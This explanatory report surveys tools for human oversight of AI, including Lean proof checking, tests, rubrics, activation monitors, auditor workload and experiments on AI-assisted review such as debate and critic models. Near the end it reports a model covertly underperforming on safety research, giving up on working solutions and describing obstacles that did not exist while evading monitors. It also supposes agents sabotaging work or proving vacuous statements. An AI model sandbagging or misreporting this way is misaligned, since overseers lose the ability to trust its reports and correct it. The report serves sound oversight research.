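For some kinds of work, a computer program can check an AI's answer, so the overseer doesn't need to be able to check it herself. The clearest case is mathematics, where software can verify a proof too long for anyone to read. The overseer still has to know what statement the proof proves. Other tools also replace only part of what she needs to know, and she can still be wrong about the rest.

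### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. A Lean file contains a statement (the claim) and a proof (a long series of small steps). A short program called the kernel checks every step. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that people have to trust the kernel but not the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof.

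AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. Hales says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

However, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless Lean version that covers all "natural numbers" is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

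Nobody could prove the careless version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose an AI agent gives the database auditor a valid proof that every record on its checklist matches the original. If the checklist is empty, the statement is true even if the agent corrupted the whole database.

The Lean Language Reference treats AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious, and describes four increasingly strict checks.

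| Check | What it catches | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks beside the theorem | Gaps in this proof | The proof may use an earlier result that nobody finished proving |
| List of the proof's assumptions | Unfinished earlier results and invented assumptions | Code can add a theorem without sending it through the kernel |
| Second run of the stored proof | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Malicious code can change what the statement means |
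| Comparison with a trusted statement, using several kernels | Changed statements and most malicious code | The trusted statement may be wrong, or all the kernels may share a bug |

For the strictest check, a person writes the statement to be proved in a separate file that the AI can't alter. The AI then supplies a proof, and a program confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The overseer no longer has to follow the proof, but she has to write down precisely what she wants to know. Kernels, the programs that check proofs, also occasionally have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that let through a false AI-assisted proof in July 2026. Lean's developers fixed it within about an hour of the report.

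### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but Xena says that the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean had not checked them, so their failure is no evidence against it. Their failure is also weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are safer. All three failed because of a single error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so the error could easily have occurred in that group by chance. The better reason to trust the checked results is that Lean's kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow.

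A manuscript may come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that including Lean code meant Lean had checked the main theorem.

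A mathematician who knows Lean can usually find such a mismatch easily, but some statements are enormous. A company called Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The file that states the theorem draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. Reading only those lines is far less work, but it requires someone who knows both Lean and this branch of algebra. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of one important family of these groups.

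Formalising every result is possible in a smaller release. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company's model wrote a Lean certificate for each of the ten results. But the same model also found the results, so a person still needs to compare each certificate with the paper.

### A true theorem with a wrong explanation

Lean can confirm a theorem even when the written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked ChatGPT for the same argument in Lean, but it found the correct factors and returned a valid proof, which passed the Lean check.

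Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the Lean code that accompanies it. At one step, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest result in the code needs five, so the code proves something weaker than the paper states. OpenAI's theorem is still correct, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's version of that step has to verify it separately.

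They also show that no program could faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result covers all possible texts, so an employer can't use it to estimate how often an AI will mistranslate an ordinary paper.

Some mathematicians are reluctant to rely on Lean. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider himself to know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them. That is a reasonable standard for understanding a theorem, but mathematicians already depend on each other's word because, as Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes, no researcher can personally verify every result. With Lean, they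 can trust a small program and whoever checked the statement, instead of everyone who wrote part of the proof.

Most oversight has no equivalent of Lean's proof checking, because nobody knows how to write "this plan is safe" or "this answer is honest" as a formal statement. Even where a formal statement exists, the proof may rest on a false assumption about the world, which Lean can't detect.

### Tests and rubrics

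Software engineers more often use tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. An expert writes the tests once, and people who know much less can run them on every new version.

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. In de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, Lean's creator describes an AI that rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, in Lean. The new version passed its tests, and the AI then proved that it was correct for every possible input. The difference matters most for rare faults. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, and an engineer tries n inputs at random:

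chance that every test passes = (1 − p)ⁿ

A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests. An engineer would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding the fault. Well-chosen inputs can expose it much sooner, but only if someone thinks of them. If an agent adds a line that exports customer records on the last day of the month, tests that run on other days will miss it.

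For work with no single right answer, experts can instead write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. One of the largest is HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. A group of 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations about health. A criterion might award points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. An AI model, GPT-4.1, then decided whether each answer met each criterion.

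Arora and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's decisions with doctors' decisions on 34 of the most widely applicable criteria. Agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and tossing a coin would score about 0.5 at best. The model did better than the average doctor on five of the seven themes in the test. Much of the disagreement was therefore among the doctors themselves, and a rubric can't resolve disagreements among the doctors who wrote it.

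A rubric also can't penalise a mistake that nobody listed. An answer could meet every criterion and still recommend a dangerous dose of a drug that the doctors hadn't expected it to mention. If developers train a model on the rubric, the model may learn to satisfy the wording without giving better advice. The criteria go out of date when medical guidance changes, and someone applying them without medical training can't tell that this has happened.

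### Prompts that make people think first

Other tools leave the judgement to the overseer but change when and how she makes it. One such tool is a cognitive forcing function, which makes people think before they can continue. For example, the auditor might have to enter her own verdict before seeing the AI's. Doctors and pilots already use similar tools, such as checklists.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that features of this kind reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment committed to an answer first, but still sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

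Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared prompts for a newer problem, judging whether a plan proposed by an AI system is any good. In their experiment, 214 people worked on writing tasks, such as a report on a set of product reviews, with an AI system that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

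The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Using both prompts seemed to be no better and possibly worse. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 54 people, so the ranking of the prompts could easily change in a larger study. Still, participants thought the less effective "what if" questions were more helpful, which gives employers a reason not to choose prompts by asking staff what they like.

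A prompt to name an assumption might have helped the auditor whose agent had checked only the oldest records. She might have noticed that the agent was assuming the newer records were like the old ones. But if she didn't know that the newer records used a different date format, she could have named the assumption and still thought it reasonable. The prompt also can't catch an agent that writes a sensible plan and then does something else. After a few hundred deliveries, she may also answer it without thinking.

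### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works out what to write next. Some monitors read these numbers instead of the model's output. One simple type, called a probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Researchers choose the weights using examples where they already know whether the model was, say, lying, and then set a score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Other tools translate the activations into ordinary sentences for people to read.

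*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so overseers who read only what a model writes could miss more of what it is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

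Anthropic uses monitors based on this research, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Even a fairly accurate monitor would leave people with a lot of work. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them sabotage, and a monitor catches 90% of the sabotage while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. It would raise about 10,000 alarms, of which 90 would be real. The auditor would have 99% less to read, but would still have to pick out the real alarms, and the monitor would miss ten acts of sabotage.

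A monitor that looks for signs of deception can't be expected to catch honest mistakes. If an agent mistakenly treats the oldest records as a fair sample, without intending to mislead, there may be no sign of deception to find. A monitor built from known examples of lying could also miss a new kind. An auditor who reads a translation of a model's activations can't check it against the original, because she can't understand the original, whereas the judge of a debate about a lease can read the lease.

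### Workload, rotation and the power to stop

People still have to open the alarms, write the formal statements and answer the prompts, and they need working conditions that let them do this properly. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

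Some participants preferred to look for the AI's weak points or concentrate on borderline grades. Others picked the tests that were easiest and most enjoyable to grade, which helps with motivation but is a poor way to find errors. The groups wanted a clear role, an understanding of how the AI decides, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with colleagues and the AI. Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into twelve recommendations for designing oversight software. The workshops didn't test whether following the recommendations helps people catch more errors, and Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that people can be wrong about what helps them.

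An employer can work out whether a workload is realistic:

people needed = deliveries per day × hours to check each ÷ hours of careful reading per person per day

If each delivery takes three hours to audit and each auditor can read carefully for six hours a day, ten deliveries a day require five auditors. With only two, each delivery gets 72 minutes. The auditors then have to lower their standards, even though the employer may never have decided to do so.

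Rotating auditors between tasks can help with fatigue. In a 1940s experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report whenever the hand made an unusually large jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Code is more varied than a dial, so auditors may be able to concentrate for longer. An employer could find out by comparing how many planted faults auditors catch early and late in a shift. Auditors could spend the rest of their time doing the underlying work themselves, as Mitchell and colleagues propose.

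Auditors also need the power to act on what they find. Gaube and colleagues distinguish stopping a single output from correcting the system that produces it. An auditor who can reject a faulty migration every morning but can't get the agent fixed needs a direct route to its developers. The power to reject work is also useless if she sees an alarm an hour after the agent has exported the records. The agent should therefore have to wait for approval before it does anything people can't undo.

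Even an auditor who has the power to reject a delivery may be reluctant to use it. If she has to write a page explaining every rejection but can approve with one click, approving is the easier choice when she is unsure. Her employer could ask for a sentence of explanation either way, and make sure she doesn't suffer for stopping good work in good faith.

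## Does AI assistance help people catch AI errors?

An auditor who can stop an agent's work still has to find what is wrong with it. Where no proof or test can do that for her, her employer could give her a second AI model as an assistant. The assistant might point out faults she would have missed, but it might also lead her to drop a correct objection.

### Critics, fact-checkers, debates and split tasks

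The auditor could use four kinds of AI assistance to check the report from the database agent, which reported no errors after checking only the 1,000 oldest records. A critic model reads the report and lists possible faults, such as the choice of records. A fact-checking assistant breaks the report into separate claims, looks up evidence for each one and may add a verdict. In a debate, two copies of a model argue over whether the migration worked, and the auditor picks the winner. Task splitting divides the question into smaller ones, such as how many date formats the database uses. The model answers those for which its confidence is high and leaves the rest to the auditor.

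These methods rely on a possible problem being easier to check than to think of. An auditor who would never have thought to ask about date formats can check in a minute whether there are two. The assistant doesn't help if it misses the problem too, or if the auditor accepts its conclusion without checking. Developers still want a person at the end of the process because, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes, many tasks are too subjective or too loosely described to check automatically.

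### Debates and critics before 2026

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results as mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. In 2023, when Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, debate did better than consultancy.

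In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Recchia and colleagues report that in consultancy, however, Khan's judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

The hidden text was probably important to the early successes. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave debaters no private information, AI judges that read a debate did not consistently do better than those that answered the question without one. An auditor can usually open the same files as the agent but lacks the knowledge to interpret them, so the early successes may not apply to her.

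Critic models produced similar results. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in AI-written code. Shi and colleagues report that CriticGPT improved people's performance, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that critics sometimes report problems that don't exist, which wastes the reviewer's time and could teach her to ignore the critics' reports.

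### Human judges in a recent debate experiment

Carro and colleagues' own experiments are the best recent evidence for debate. They recruited 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as mirror life. In the main debate condition, people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

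The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group's accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing. If debate had only confused the judges into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by about nine points. Only the other seven or eight points suggest that the true side had an advantage. With about 100 people in each condition, the final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance.

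Pooling several people's votes, with more weight given to confident ones, helped more, and the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help. Judges' confidence also helped predict their accuracy. Those who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made only 28% of the judgements.

Stronger models may make any of these methods harder to use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study that tested oversight in four games, including one that involved finding hidden backdoors in code. Debate had the highest success rate, but success fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

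### Opportunity and risk

The experiment by Shi and colleagues is the largest test of assistance on tasks related to AI safety. As the first section described, committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of 3,957 items and the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 65.3%. To see what people could add, Shi and colleagues define two quantities:

opportunity = share of items that people get right and the model gets wrong

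risk = share of items that people get wrong and the model gets right

The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

An employer who replaced all the model's answers with people's answers would gain 12.7 points of accuracy and lose 15.5. If the employer could always tell which answer was right, they would get the 12.7-point gain without the loss. That gain is the simplest form of complementarity, and assistance doesn't increase this gain if it only makes people more accurate where the model is already right.

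Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet wrote up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The rater saw the answers in random order, without seeing how confident the model was. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest blank.

| Items | No help | With Sonnet's candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
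| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Those Sonnet got right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

AI assistance barely changed the committees' overall accuracy, but assisted committees correctly answered far fewer of the items that Sonnet got wrong. Of about 1,370 such items, unaided committees got about 500 right and assisted committees about 280. Assisted committees made up for most of this loss with about 190 more correct answers on items that Sonnet also got right. The share of all items that the committee got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Even someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the committee would therefore reach only about 72% accuracy with assisted committees, instead of 78% with unaided ones.

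Task splitting followed the same pattern. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that task splitting helped a little.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran each condition as a separate study in July and August 2026, with different raters for each condition within any one dataset and no record of random assignment. The assisted raters could therefore have been less skilled or less careful, but a weaker group should do worse on everything. These raters did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, most likely because they followed it.

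The change matters most when a mistake is dangerous. One set of items asked whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Unaided committees recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for committees that saw candidate answers and 84.9% for those with split tasks. The assisted committees also approved more of the safe plans, so part of the change may be response bias, meaning a greater readiness to approve plans in general.

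### How the help led people astray

Showing people several answers, which is meant to make them question the first one, seldom did so in a study by Shi and colleagues. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another on its list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right answer on questions about deception, and 16% did on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. The raters couldn't see the ranking, so they may have chosen the top-ranked answer because Sonnet's reasons for it sounded better.

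In one example, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group. The chatbot chose "statistically less likely", which assumed the user was male. The user then asked about their gender, and the chatbot replied that it had no information. Three unaided raters all recognised this reply as deceptive. Three other raters saw candidate answers, including one that described the reply as truthful and one that pointed out the earlier assumption, and two of these raters decided the chatbot had been honest.

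Splitting a task into smaller questions can fail even when the model's final answer is correct. Another question asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other people. Gemini answered it correctly, but raters saw only its smaller questions, some with answers filled in. The three raters each started from a different fact that Gemini had supplied, and each chose a different wrong director. These examples show how assistance can go wrong, but Shi and colleagues took them from the items with the largest effects, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

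Following the model isn't always automation bias. Someone who is right 55% of the time on a subject, and knows that the model is right 75% of the time, will be right most often by always accepting the model's answer. But an overseer who does this gives her employer no information beyond the model's answers.

### Evidence without a verdict

One way to keep people's judgement independent is to give them the model's evidence and withhold its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. A fact-checking model did the same by splitting the sentence into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations and reaching a verdict.

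The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of unaided people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore used people's answers for those 280 sentences and the model's for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then tried nine kinds of help on the sentences the model was unsure about, with a separate group of about 70 people for each. Only one, which showed search results and selected quotations, clearly improved accuracy. With this help, people did better on sentences the model got right and no worse on those it got wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the model was right but made people significantly worse where it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out.

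Jain and colleagues repeated the quotation test with more raters, so that they could take majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The gain over the model alone is easy to calculate:

gain = share of items passed to people × (people's accuracy − model's accuracy on those items)

People received about 15% of the sentences and were 24 points more accurate on them, for an overall gain of about 3.5 points. Few other studies have shown that people and AI can do better together on a realistic task where the AI is better overall.

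In a later round with the same pool of raters, the quotations no longer helped. Unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. Showing people the full reasoning with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate than giving them no help. By then, passing the uncertain sentences to unaided people gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, only a point below the best assisted result. Practice probably explains much of the improvement in unaided accuracy, though less able raters may also have dropped out. Either way, an employer that tested its assistant only once, on new staff, could keep using it long after it stopped helping.

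### Does the result hold for other tasks?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested similar methods with more than 420 people on 1,886 items, including exam questions, long stories, fact-finding and deception detection. The model, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the test items and people on 49.9%. The opportunity was only 8.9%, and passing uncertain items to people raised accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points.

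On the items where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. That is slightly above the model's own 37.7%, but with only 122 test items, the difference is less than one question. Most of the improvement again came from items the model had got right.

The table shows how accuracy changed with each kind of help, in percentage points.

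| Help | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 |
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3 |
| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Task splitting (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

Both positive figures in the last column could be due to chance. Jain and Xu also gave people only items on which the AI had low confidence, whereas Shi's figures include mistakes the AI made with high confidence. People may be more likely to accept those mistakes, and an overseer would never see them if the system passed on only low-confidence items.

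In Xu and colleagues' experiment, task splitting raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on fact-finding, 18 on very hard exam questions and 25 on questions about long stories, but lowered it by nearly 42 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 122 items were spread over eight datasets, so a 25-point change amounts to only a few questions and the individual figures are rough.

Splitting made no difference on any of the three sets of questions about deception. The model had divided the conversations by topic, so a chat about gardening became a list of questions about gardening, with none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A split audit of the database could go wrong in the same way if it included a dozen questions about whether the migration ran smoothly but none about where else the records went.

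### Two attempts to make people doubt the AI

Most debate experiments assign the AI a side at random, so people have no reason to trust it. Real overseers usually know what the system has concluded and that it tends to be right. Recchia and colleagues recreated this situation in two experiments with an AI that was right on 75% of the questions. They chose law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that participants would have little relevant knowledge. In the earlier chatbot study, people's own knowledge probably contributed to the good results.

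In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, then questioned GPT-3.5 and could change their minds. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the AI's answer every time.

Reading both arguments made no clear difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% for people who read them and 69% for those who didn't. But when the AI was wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs replicating. It fits a result from Jain and colleagues, who showed some raters two opposing fact-checks. These raters did not over-rely on the AI when it was wrong, but it didn't help them when it was right, and they may simply have ignored it.

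Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which people had reached the right answer even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI had changed its answer by itself. In another 40, people had caught it contradicting itself, pieced together useful information from its replies, or both. Catching contradictions works when a model's answers are inconsistent, but it would fail if the model were consistently wrong or carefully deceptive.

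The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they recorded a first guess, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

The lists did not help. People with them were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. Specialists judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to be useful. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without AI help also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but differences between researchers seem to have mattered more than the AI's help.

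After researching the AI's answer, people became more confident in it even when it was wrong. In the second part of the experiment, a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any part of the explanation as support for the conclusion. If an AI's analysis of a lease contains nine true statements and one false one, a reviewer who confirms three of the true ones may feel that she has checked the analysis.

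These freelancers searched for evidence after reading the AI's conclusion, whereas Jain's most successful group saw evidence without a conclusion. The tasks differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that an auditor should see the agent's records and the relevant rules before seeing any model's assessment of them.

### The case for assistance

Assistance sometimes produces large gains. Both of Shi and colleagues' methods raised people's accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of questions about when fairness requires treating groups differently. People did badly on these questions without help, so an employer who needed humans to answer them would have good reason to provide it.

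The assistance brought people's accuracy closer to the model's but not above it, so an employer who could use the model's answers directly would gain no accuracy from the committees. On the 58 fairness questions that Shi and colleagues kept for testing, committees given Sonnet's candidate answers scored 69.0%, while Sonnet alone scored 84.5%. Committees given Gemini's split tasks scored 72.4%, the same as Gemini alone.

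This is a common result. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI. Jain and colleagues met that condition by giving people only the sentences on which the model was weak. Meeting it will become harder as models improve, and requires knowing which items the model is weak on.

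A model's stated confidence is only a rough guide to whether its answer is right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 setups for choosing between human and AI answers on each item. Even with the best rule for each setup, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A system that passes only low-confidence answers to a person would therefore miss many confident mistakes.

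Jain and colleagues give another reason to keep people involved: future AI raters might deliberately sabotage the rating process. A developer who accepts this can't simply replace people with the more accurate model, so they should compare assisted people with unaided ones. The gains on fairness questions then count in favour of assistance. But the developer is paying for human judgement because the model may be wrong, so help that makes people miss the model's errors removes much of the reason for paying them.

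### Can an overseer rely on the assistant?

An employer might try to avoid shared mistakes by choosing an assistant from a different company than the agent's. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that this helps less than adding people. They measured how strongly two sources tend to be right and wrong on the same items, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect match. Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, scored 0.60. Unaided people paired with either model scored about 0.41.

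Picking the right answer whenever either of the two models gave it would result in 74.9% accuracy. Doing the same with three ordinary raters and one model would result in 78% to 79%. The raters therefore had more to add than a second advanced model, even though they were slightly less accurate than either model alone. They add less once they start to follow the assistant.

A shared assistant can also make overseers' judgments more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four reviewers rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with four people and one paper is very weak evidence, but if a shared critique does make ratings more similar, an employer could mistake the agreement for independent opinions.

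The assistant may also do worse work than it can. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report about its GPT-6 Astra model. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as research into AI capabilities, but only about 10% on matching tasks presented as safety research. It did not tell users it was holding back. Staff had seen it give up on solutions that worked and describe obstacles that didn't exist, and OpenAI's monitors missed most of this.

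OpenAI found that the drop was linked to ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of them. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost no gap, but OpenAI said in Astra's safety overview that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

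The research tasks in OpenAI's report show that a model's performance can depend on the apparent purpose of the work. That could matter for an assistant that audits AI agents, because auditing them is safety work. But the tasks didn't involve reviewing another model's work, so they don't show that AI critics hold back.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 code files are faulty, and a critic normally catches 80 of them without any false alarms. The auditor can then expect about 2% of the files it passes to be faulty. If the critic's success fell by the same proportion as Astra's, it would catch only 50, and more than 5% of the passed files would be faulty. In both cases, the auditor would see an empty list of problems for every passed file.
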